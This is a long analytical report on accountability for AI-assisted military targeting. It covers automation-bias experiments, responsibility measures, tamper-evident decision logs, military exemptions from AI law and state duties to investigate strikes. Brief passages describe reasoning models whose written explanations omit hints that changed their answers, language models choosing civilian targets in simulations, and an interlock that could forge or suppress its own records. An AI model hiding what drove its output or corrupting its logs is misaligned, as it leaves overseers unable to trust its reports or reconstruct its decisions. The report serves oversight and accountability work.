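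Competence means knowing how the tool tends to fail. Devitt gives the example of a model trained to predict severe Covid-19 from scans of patients, some standing and some lying down. Because the patients lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, the model learned to predict severity from posture. A doctor who saw only the score would have had no reason to suspect this. Similarly, an officer who is an expert on missile stores may not know that a program classifies any building with lorries at night as a missile store.

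Experience with an accurate tool does not necessarily make people better at catching its errors. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A program that is right 99 times in a row gives its user little practice at spotting an error in the hundredth case, so training needs to include known mistakes.

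Finally, the approver must be able to refuse and have the refusal stand. Most approvers can do so on paper, but in practice an officer may have to justify each refusal in writing but not each approval, or may know that a superior will reverse her or that her unit has a daily quota to meet. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which an organisation gives someone a duty without the authority to carry it out. If an officer has approved 4,000 targets and refused none, an investigator has reason to ask what happened to colleagues who tried to refuse, though her record does not prove that she lacked the power to do so.

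The default also matters. In some systems a strike needs a person's consent (the human is "in the loop"), while in others it goes ahead unless a person stops it ("on the loop"). Douer and Meyer find that both arrangements can leave the human with the same influence, but their model does not include time. If an officer has ten seconds to react and is answering a telephone call, the strike does not happen under the first arrangement but goes ahead under the second, where her silence is poor evidence that she decided to allow it.

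When one of these conditions is missing, the search for who made the decision should turn to the person who controlled that condition. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if senior people issue standing procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those senior people and not with a biased operator.

### What experiments show about following the machine

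Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. It can also lead them to do nothing because the system gave no warning, an error of omission. Nearly all the experimental evidence relevant to targeting concerns errors of commission.

The largest study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The probability of switching after AI advice was about 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little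 more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The pattern suggests that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, though switching was not always a mistake.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports more alarming results. In the first experiment, 135 participants acted as drone operators in a simulation. They saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol, and then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of them. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9 per cent. Their initial identifications were accurate 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed, close to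 the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed also became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement carried no information. So if software confirms what an officer already thought, her certainty may not show that she checked. However, the task tested memory and gave participants no way to look again, and people who can barely remember what they saw have some reason to accept a second opinion. Holbrook and colleagues also did not intend the task as a model of military procedure.

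Studies with military participants came later. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked with an adviser for three months of a strategy course. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice among five options that traded the lives of soldiers against those of civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets (about 48 per cent) changed their answer, at almost the same rate for the robot and the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed again.

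The cadets deferred no more to a machine than to a colleague, which supports the view that commanders have always depended on advice. But so many cadets reversed themselves twice on such an important question that the result is less reassuring. The sample was small, though, and because every cadet received advice, some may have changed their answers only because they were asked again.

The most relevant study so far is by Kahn and colleagues, who repeated the aircraft test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those with right advice, and the public in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong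 advice alone, the predicted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told it was still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably exaggerates their distrust, because the totals suggest that the figure includes people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. But refusing a machine's advice is not in itself a sign of good judgement, and it can be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board after, by Kahn and colleagues' account, rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

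Differences between participants may explain much of the disagreement among studies of automation bias. A review of studies of people working with AI, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found the bias in nine studies and not in four. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers doing unfamiliar tasks they had no stake in. The evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks close to their own jobs.

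This counts against the claim that approvers inevitably come to accept whatever they are given. Trained people who can see the evidence can resist most bad advice, at least for ten rounds. But participants in all four experiments made up their own minds before they received advice, whereas an officer who opens a list of nominations sees the recommendation first. The cadets were also not yet officers, and nobody tested them at the end of a twelve-hour shift. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect errors of omission. Staff reportedly made that kind of error before the Minab strike, when some expected Maven to flag stale intelligence.

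The danger to civilians also depends on how often the software is wrong. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three language models that have since been surpassed. All three chose civilian targets, with averages ranging from 0.9 per simulation for Gemini 2.5 to 3.47 for Llama 3.1. The models acted without human review, so these figures can't be used to estimate error rates in current military systems, but they illustrate the kind of proposal an approver has to catch.

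### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people who supervise automated systems can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the control-room staff. A light on their panel had misled them because it showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, not whether the valve had closed.

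A force can create a crumple zone by requiring a signature on every target but giving the signer neither the time nor the information to refuse, because this arranges in advance who will take the blame. Devitt calls such signers "cooked apples", meaning competent, well-meaning operators whom the institution has put in an impossible position, in contrast to "bad apples", who commit crimes deliberately. In Devitt's view, a person who cannot engage critically with an AI system's output is not sufficiently informed to be responsible for it, whatever their formal place in the loop. Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to the interviews that researchers already use to study how practitioners make hard decisions. A force could ask such questions during an exercise to learn which approvers feel unable to refuse.

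The concept is limited as a defence because it describes people who had little control but receive a lot of the blame. It does not fit a senior commander who demanded the tempo, ignored warnings or accepted the software despite its known faults, or an operator who had a real chance to check and chose not to. An inquiry should compare the blame each person faces with the control that person had, and then identify who held the rest of the control.

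### Two ways to measure a contribution

Researchers have tried to put numbers on how much a person contributed to an outcome. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from whether an act was decisive. They count the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on that act alone. If that number is *k*, the person's degree of responsibility is

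1 / (*k* + 1).

Suppose a strike needs approval from all five officers, so any one of them can stop it. Each approval is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each officer's degree of responsibility is 1. Now suppose the strike needs three votes from a board of five, and all five vote for it. Two of the other members would have to vote against the strike before any one member's vote became decisive, so *k* is 2 and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

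The five officers' responsibility adds up to 5, because this kind of responsibility is not a fixed amount divided among them. Requiring more signatures does not dilute anyone's responsibility as long as each signature is necessary, but deciding by majority vote does. An armed force that wants its approvers to take their role seriously should therefore give each of them a veto.

This agrees with how people tend to assign responsibility within groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, describes experiments in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgments better than simpler models did. But the measure applies to events as well as people, so the software's nomination also scores 1 if it was necessary for the strike.

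The formula also leaves out what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame". This is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what she believed before she acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

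The same reasoning applies to the warehouse. If the commander's approval was necessary and she saw a 5 per cent chance that it would kill civilians, her degree of blame for their deaths is 0.05. If an alert she ignored would have raised her estimate to 20 per cent, her degree of blame is 0.2 when judged by what she should have known. Chockler and Halpern leave it to the law whether to judge her by what she believed or by what she should have known. Their definitions leave out intention, which criminal law considers.

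Douer and Meyer measure something else: how far a person's actions, over many cases, depart from what the machine's advice would predict. They define the human share as

H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

where Z is the action taken and Y is the machine's advice. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether a strike will happen, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the advice is known. If the advice settles the matter, the human share is 0. If the advice is no help in predicting the action, the share is 1.

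Imagine a program that recommends a strike in half of all cases and advises against it in the other half. An operator departs from the advice 2 per cent of the time, equally often in each direction. Strikes still happen in half of all cases, so H(Z) is 1. With a departure rate of *p*, the remaining uncertainty is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This gives a human share of about 0.14 for an operator who departs 2 per cent of the time and about 0.72 for one who departs 20 per cent of the time.

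Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system and calculated what a perfectly rational operator would do. When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, the human share of responsibility fell below 20 per cent. At more than three times as good, it was close to zero. The operator could overrule the machine in every case but had little reason to. Douer and Meyer's later experiment, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), found the same pattern in real people. Participants' measured share and their sense of responsibility both fell as the machine improved, and they judged their contribution quite accurately. An officer who tells an inquiry that she mostly passed on the computer's recommendations may be describing her role correctly.

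A court should not treat the score as a measure of care. An operator who ignores the advice and tosses a coin gets the maximum score of 1, while one who investigates every case thoroughly and agrees each time because the machine was right gets 0. The method also relies on people and software behaving consistently over time, which is doubtful when engineers update programs during a campaign and staff become tired. An average also cannot show how an officer handled a particular strike, since an officer with a score of 0.14 for the month may still have spent an hour on the warehouse.

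The measure also has a problem with software that only nominates targets. If the program's output is always "strike", it doesn't help predict what the operator will do, so H(Z|Y) equals H(Z) and the human share is 1 by definition. An operator who approves 999 nominations and refuses one therefore scores 1. If she approves all 1,000, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A meaningful figure would have to include the candidates that the program discarded, which the operator may never have seen.

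A more direct test would check whether approvers can tell good nominations from bad ones. Airport security services test their screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they examine. An armed force could run an exercise at the pace it expects in war and include out-of-date folders on buildings it knows are civilian among the nominations. If officers approve nearly all of those folders, their commander knows before a war starts that their approval does little to protect civilians.

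## Records that show who did what

An exercise can show how approvers usually perform, but an inquiry into a particular strike needs evidence of what happened at the time. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, software outputs and human acts led to a decision. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), accountability depends on records that make actions and the reasons for them traceable.

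*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for one recoverable chain that links the user's request, the data retrieved, the software's intermediate steps, the checks, the human approval and the final action. The record of a strike also needs the age of each source, the settings, the software's stated confidence, what the screen displayed, any objections and the legal advice.

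### Eight entries for the warehouse

The invented record below covers the strike on the warehouse. Real entries would also give each person's name.

| Time | Entry | Question it answers | What an inquiry loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days earlier | A colonel accepts an engineer's proposal to lower the cut-off for "missile store" from 0.90 to 0.80 | Who decided how much doubt to accept? | The cut-off appears to have come with the product |
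| 02:10 | Program version 4.2 scores the warehouse 0.84, using a month of lorry movements and a folder last revised 26 months ago | What did the software use and produce? | Nobody can tell a data fault from a software fault |
| 02:14 | An analyst asks a language model to "list the evidence that this site stores missiles" and gets four points | Did the question invite a one-sided answer? | The summary looks like a neutral finding |
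| 02:19 | The analyst comments in the folder: "Lorries carry aid markings. Request fresh check." | Who had doubts, and when? | The objection survives only in memory |
| 02:26 | The legal adviser opens the summary but not the folder, and writes: "Lawful if the site stores missiles" | What did the advice assume? | The advice looks like clearance for the whole strike |
| 02:31 | Saved screen image: title, score and photograph, with the age warning and the comment under a closed tab | What could the approver see? | The inquiry may assume she saw everything in the system |
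| 02:32 | A major standing in for the duty officer approves after 50 seconds. Reason given: "High score, regular lorry traffic" | Who approved, with what authority and why? | Only a post or a shared login remains |
| 02:50 | The order goes to the launching unit with coordinates and weapon | Did the unit attack what the major approved? | A wrong approval and a wrong launch look the same |

With this record, an inquiry can question each person about a specific act. The program would not have nominated the warehouse under the old cut-off, so the strike could not have happened without the colonel's choice to change it. The analyst raised the right doubt, but whoever designed the screen had put comments where a hurried officer would miss them. The major could have opened the tab. Whether she chose to take only 50 seconds depends on how many other targets were waiting, so the record should also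 show the length of the queue.

A score of 0.84 means an 84 per cent chance of being right only if testing has shown that such scores are right about that often. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent of the time in snow, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. If each entry linked the score to test results from similar conditions, an inquiry could judge how much trust the score deserved.

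Records of this kind could settle one of the disputes about Minab. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo argues that platforms like Maven let planners choose their datasets and include functions that flag old data. She concludes that if officers fed Maven outdated data, their failure to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. But Palantir's later additions to Maven suggest that it lacked a function for flagging old data in February. The saved settings and screen images from the day of the strike would show whether the function existed, whether anyone had switched it off, and whether a warning reached the people who approved the target.

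### Why the software is hard to reconstruct

An entry that lists only "Maven" would not identify the AI model used. Just Security cites a sworn declaration from June 2026 in which the Pentagon's AI chief stated that a government version of xAI's Grok chatbot had contributed to Maven's workflows during the Iran war. Maven also used Anthropic's Claude, so an investigator would need to know which model handled which step.

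*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the purchase of a hypothetical targeting program. After a failure, the team running the program might be unable to tell whether the cause was a code flaw that an attacker exploited, poisoned training data, a compromised model or an untrustworthy component from another supplier. Pentagon purchasing rules only partly cover this kind of tracing, and the team has to plan for it before the program enters service. Software agents add more steps to trace because they use other tools and delegate work to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for agents' logs to cover the whole chain of decisions and actions as well as the model's output.

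The supplier may have replaced the model by the time an inquiry begins. A version number helps only if someone kept that version, its settings and the database as it was at the time of the incident. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes a civilian rule on this point in the European Union's AI Act. After a serious incident, the system's provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

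Even an exact copy of a model may not repeat its answer. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same request to one language model 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch slightly changes the arithmetic. The team made all 1,000 answers identical by rewriting parts of the software, but this made the model run more slowly. An armed force should therefore save the original output, since it may not be able to reproduce it. Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether the recommendation was typical.

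Asking a model to explain its answer is of limited help, because a plausible explanation can leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints into test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. Both models have since been replaced by newer ones, and the experiment did not involve choosing targets. An investigator should still treat a model's explanation as one more output and test the cause directly, for example by removing the lorry movements from the input and checking whether the warehouse's score falls.

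Some evidence never reaches a log. A drone that loses contact can store its records and send them later, unless it crashes first. A missile destroys its own memory on impact. The force using these systems can at least record the target and the mission's limits before launch.

Speech is harder to record. A commander may say "go" across a room, and an analyst may mention her doubts in a corridor. Airliners record cockpit conversation for this reason, and an operations centre could do the same. If it doesn't, whoever receives a spoken order can log the speaker, the words and the time, and the commander can confirm the entry afterwards. The log should show when a confirmation was late, since hindsight may have influenced it.

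### What a tamper-evident log can prove

An inquiry also has to know that nobody has rewritten the record. A tamper-evident log relies on a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters a single comma. The hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

*hₙ* = H(*eₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*),

where *eₙ* is the text of entry number *n* and H is the hash function. If someone deletes the analyst's comment from 02:19, every later hash stops matching.

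A force that controls the whole log could still recalculate all the hashes after changing an entry. To prevent this, it can send the latest hash every few minutes to an outside office, such as an inspector general. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents. A related structure, the Merkle tree, lets an investigator confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million by checking about 20 hashes, without reading the other entries.

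These techniques are well established. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) deals with the narrower problem of when a program may treat an entry as safely stored. If the program displays its recommendation before storing the record, a crash can leave an officer acting on a recommendation of which no record survives. Waiting until the record is safely stored avoids this but delays the recommendation.

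A tamper-evident log cannot show that an entry was true when someone made it. If the folder wrongly describes a missile store, the log preserves the mistake. It also cannot show a telephone call that nobody logged, or whether the major read what was on her screen. If a whole shift shares one login, the log does not show who was at the keyboard. An amendment listed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026) would let the Pentagon test commercial products that verify which person authorised a "consequential" action.

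### Civilian duties and military exclusions

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

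Six months would be too short for a disputed strike such as Minab, which the Pentagon was still investigating almost seven months later.

The Act's most specific logging rules cover systems that identify people at a distance, such as police face recognition. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. A similar rule for software like Lavender would give an inquiry much of what it needs.

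For other systems, the Act does not specify what the log must contain. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that the Act never defines "traceability", and that the official request for a technical standard refers back to the Act for the details. A draft standard on logging was open for comment until August 2026. The Act also treats a chain of several tools and a model as a single system with one provider, which would be a poor fit for Maven. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) finds the same lack of detail in other rules, which agree on the need for times, identities, context and protection against tampering, but none of which sets a format that covers them all.

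Armed forces are exempt even from these general duties. Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so if a company also sells the same product to a police force, the Act covers that use. One reason given in the Act's preamble for the exclusion is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

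The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights has a similar gap. It requires states to document relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights and to give it to authorised bodies. But Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the convention, just as the Council's 1949 founding statute excludes them from its work in general.

### Whether the law of war implies a log

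No treaty expressly requires armed forces to log their use of AI. The nearest rule is in Protocol V (2003) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which the United States is a party. It requires states, as far as practicable, to record and keep information about the explosive weapons they use, so that others can clear unexploded ones later. For the warehouse strike, this record would give the type, number and location of the missiles, but not who approved the strike or why. The protocol also weakens any claim that a duty to log decisions is too obvious to need writing down, since governments wrote down a recording duty when they wanted one.

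The duty to take precautions partly supports a requirement to keep records. Nobody can do everything feasible to verify a target without knowing where the evidence came from and how old it is, so that information has to be available before the attack. The duty does not by itself oblige the force to keep the information afterwards. But because targeting takes days and shifts change, an officer who relies on a colleague's earlier check needs some record of it.

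The duty to investigate suspected violations supports keeping the record. A state that accepts this duty cannot reasonably delete the evidence or buy software that never produces any. Interviews were often enough before computers, but they no longer are, because no witness will remember which version of a program scored one target among a thousand. Together, these duties support a basic record of what the force relied on, who approved the attack and when. The argument that they already require keeping every prompt and screen image is weaker.

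### "Traceable" in the Pentagon and in Congress

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, one of which is that AI should be "traceable". This means that relevant personnel should understand the technology, and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. The wording mostly concerns how the Pentagon develops a system and does not require anyone to log each use. Drawing on their work for a US national commission on AI, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) warned in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* that there is often a gap between such principles and practice.

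The principle was still official policy in October 2026, when GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit office, described "Responsible AI" as the Pentagon's approach to carrying out the 2020 principles. But the office in charge had problems with staffing and coordination, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritizes speed. According to Blycha, Myint and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy within 90 days. In November, they found no public sign that it had done so.

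Several bills would turn the principle into a legal duty. U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require records of target-selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance". The bill refers to the 2020 principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so the Pentagon could not weaken the bill by rewriting them later.

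However, Schiff's bill applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, which may not include headquarters software. It also exempts most semi-autonomous weapons from the review at which officials would confirm that a system has secure logging. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's draft bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) is broader, because its list of "high-consequence" uses includes "intelligence support to lethal targeting". Just Security reports that Gillibrand's bill requires documentation and audits for such uses, and that a bill by Senator Mark Kelly would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions.

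The annual defence bill was the most likely route into law. The House version required the Pentagon to add auditability and traceability to its directive, and extended the directive to software for target development and "engagement recommendation" (as quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine). The House Armed Services Committee also proposed a programme to report and track AI incidents, and the Senate version included a store of reports on military AI failures. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) followed on 8 December.

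Just Security finds that the Senate bills offer little guidance on which records armed forces must keep to reconstruct a decision. Incident reports would not fill that gap, because a program that correctly reads an outdated file has not malfunctioned, so the problem might go unreported.

### Putting the orders into the machine

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" for AI agents in business, government and defence that would combine the record with the permission to act. An armed force would first register each system and the state of its model, so that a system loses its authority after an unauthorised update. Australian defence policy already requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for every AI function, and the architecture would store that officer's name with the limits of the delegated authority. Each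 further delegation could narrow those limits but not widen them.

Planners would write the rules of engagement and the mission plan in two forms, ordinary language and clauses that a program can test. Before the system acts, a component called the "legal interlock" would check the proposed act against the clauses and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named officer. It would then record the version of the rules it applied, the result and a hash of the input. Some kinds of attack would need permission from several officers, each through a separate interlock.

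The paper's worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. An onboard chip tests each manoeuvre, even when the drone has lost contact. The drone's authority expires at limits set in the plan, and it sends back its records when contact is restored. This approach suits a machine whose orders concern areas, times and types of target, but it is less suited to legal judgements, because no simple clause can settle whether expected civilian harm would be "excessive". The paper accepts that such questions still require judgement.

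The architecture's interlock would also reject intelligence whose source or integrity it cannot verify. The Minab entry would probably have passed, because it came from the right agency and nobody had tampered with it. The record would at least have identified the entry the strike relied on. But a hash is useful only if someone has kept the input to compare it with, and the architecture makes a full recording optional.

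Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that an interlock could forge or suppress its own records, but they have not yet published a full analysis of such threats or the results of their simulations. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

### Objections from the operations room

An enemy who obtained detailed records would learn which sources a force trusts and which mistakes its software makes. That is a good reason to classify the records, but not to avoid making them, because who may obtain them is a separate question.

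Capture is a more serious risk for equipment near the front. A device can encrypt each entry with a key that cannot decrypt it, send the entry to headquarters and delete its own copy. It can also change its signing key after each entry and destroy the old one, so a captor cannot forge earlier entries unnoticed. The collection at headquarters then becomes an attractive target for hackers, which is a reason to store its parts separately.

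Keeping these records should take little staff time, even during a war. Software can record most of the entries in the warehouse example automatically, so people would mainly add reasons and objections. If typing a reason took 30 seconds per target, approvers across the whole force would have spent a total of just under three hours a day on the Iran campaign's daily average of 340 targets, and a little over eight hours on the 1,000 targets of the first day. If a headquarters cannot spare that time, its officers are approving attacks too quickly to explain their reasons.

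The fear of self-incrimination is harder to address. If officers expect prosecutors to read every comment, they may write nothing useful or settle difficult matters by telephone. Rules against forced confessions give them limited protection, because they log approvals as part of their duties rather than in response to an investigator's questions. In aviation, safety investigators work separately from prosecutors, and many countries restrict the use of cockpit recordings in court. A force could partly solve the problem in the same way, by separating its lessons-learned reviews from disciplinary cases, but a complete ban on using the records in court would also protect officers who broke the law.

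Officers who did their jobs well have the most to lose if no record exists. Without the entry at 02:19, the analyst who asked for a fresh check would look like just another person who worked on the warehouse file.

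## Investigating a strike in which AI took part

Keeping records of a strike does not oblige anyone to review them. Suppose the file on the warehouse contains every entry from the lowered cut-off to the launch order, and an aid organisation announces that its staff died in the building. Someone still has to decide whether to open an inquiry, what kind it should be and who should lead it. International law requires inquiries in some cases but provides little guidance on how to conduct them.

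### What obliges a state to investigate

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require every state to search for people who may have committed "grave breaches", the most serious violations, and to try them or hand them over for trial elsewhere, whatever their nationality. Additional Protocol I extended the list to wilful attacks on civilians and to indiscriminate attacks launched with the knowledge that civilian harm would be excessive. States must "suppress" all other violations, for example by disciplining the people involved or changing their orders. Rule 158 in the ICRC's study of customary law, which covers war crimes generally, requires states to investigate those allegedly committed by their nationals or armed forces or on their territory, and to prosecute suspects where appropriate.

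Human rights law requires investigation in more cases, because the duty to investigate comes from the right to life and does not depend on suspicion of a war crime. The European Court of Human Rights has held since 1995 that a state must effectively investigate deaths caused by its agents' use of force. The UN Human Rights Committee finds a similar duty in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and in 2018 it interpreted the Covenant's right to life as covering people abroad whom a state's military activities affect directly and foreseeably. The United States is a party to the Covenant but denies that it applies outside US territory.

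Governments and lawyers disagree about whether a suspected mistake is enough to trigger the duty under IHL. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), Denmark, France, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom argued that IHL deliberately contains no general duty to investigate every death in armed conflict, only a duty that arises in certain circumstances. On a strict reading, a force that believes it made an honest error has nothing to investigate, because such an error is not a war crime. The Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany argued in 2011 that the duty covers suspected violations of IHL in general.

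The strict reading has a practical flaw, because the inquiry usually has to find out whether a strike was an honest mistake. Human Rights Watch made this point about Minab in March, saying that investigators should ask whether those responsible acted recklessly and what they should have known about the school. A failure to verify a target also breaches the duty of precaution even when nobody committed a crime, and states must suppress such breaches. A suspected mistake should therefore lead at least to a non-criminal inquiry, though not necessarily to an immediate criminal investigation.

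### The 2019 guidelines, from record to publication

States long had no agreed standard for such investigations, according to Just Security's *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of International Humanitarian Law*. To fill the gap, the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a law institute, launched a set of guidelines written in 2019 by Noam Lubell, Jelena Pejic and Claire Simmons. The guidelines are not binding, but they describe a sequence of steps that most armed forces could follow.

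An investigation begins with the routine recording of operations, before anything goes wrong. After an incident, the commander on the scene should preserve evidence and report what happened. An air strike has no commander on the scene, so in the warehouse case the equivalent would be to save the aircraft's video, the program's settings and the folder as it stood that night. The force should also be ready to receive allegations from outsiders, since the aid organisation may know about the deaths before the headquarters does.

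The next step is a quick assessment of the facts to decide what should follow. If there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime, there should be a criminal investigation. Other possible violations call for an administrative investigation, which can examine training, orders and procedures as well as individual conduct. If an administrative investigation finds signs of a crime, those conducting it should refer the case to criminal investigators.

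The assessment of the warehouse strike would probably lead to an administrative inquiry, since the major who approved the strike believed the score. If the investigators then learned that the colonel had lowered the cut-off after a test showed that the program often mistook aid depots for missile stores, they would have grounds to refer the colonel's decision. They could learn this only by examining how the cut-off was changed twelve days before the strike.

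Under the guidelines, a criminal investigation should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt, and the investigators should come from outside the chain of command under examination. Administrative inquiries can be less formal, but the people whose conduct is at issue should not run them. The guidelines also call for as much openness with the public and the families of the dead as security allows. States have much discretion in how they apply these standards. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that states rarely share details of how they gather and weigh evidence, so outsiders often cannot tell whether an inquiry met any standard.

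### Israel's Turkel Commission

Israel had already reviewed its system in more detail than most states had. After Israeli forces killed activists on a ship bound for Gaza in 2010, the government set up a commission under Jacob Turkel, a retired Supreme Court judge. In its second report, in February 2013, the commission concluded that Israel's system generally met its international obligations but recommended eighteen changes.

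Like the later guidelines, the commission distinguished criminal investigations from lesser inquiries and wanted a rapid assessment to determine which was needed. It was more specific than the guidelines about who should make it. Commanders had relied on operational debriefings, in which soldiers explain to their superiors what went wrong. Israeli law generally bars using these statements as evidence at trial, to encourage soldiers to speak frankly. The commission thought debriefings were useful for learning lessons but a poor basis for deciding whether to prosecute. It proposed that a separate team, with expertise in military operations, international law and investigation, make the assessment and report to the military's chief lawyer within weeks.

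The military created such a mechanism in 2014, and it can work quickly. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza. Within four days the military had published findings and dismissed two officers, whom it identified by post. However, the reserve general who led the inquiry, Yoav Har-Even, was also chief executive of Rafael, a state-owned arms manufacturer. That may not have affected a case about drone operators' decisions, but an investigator who runs a defence company would have a conflict of interest in a case about targeting software. One fast inquiry also does not establish that the system works. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem stopped referring complaints to military investigators in 2016 because it regarded the system as a whitewash.

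### The Kunduz air strike and Hanan v. Germany

A case from Afghanistan became the European Court's main test of how well a state had investigated an air strike. On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base. The insurgents got villagers to help drain off fuel. At the base, the German commander watched video from a surveillance aircraft while one of his captains questioned an informant through an interpreter. The commander is Colonel K. in the Court's judgment and Colonel Klein in Opinio Juris' *Germany before the European Court of Human Rights* (2020).

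When the aircraft ran low on fuel, the allied headquarters said it would send another only if troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein declared that they were, which was untrue in the ordinary sense. Two American F-15s arrived at about 1.10 a.m. The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, but Klein refused. The informant had told the captain in at least seven calls that only insurgents were present. At 1.49 the aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs. Abdul Hanan's sons, aged twelve and eight, were among the dead.

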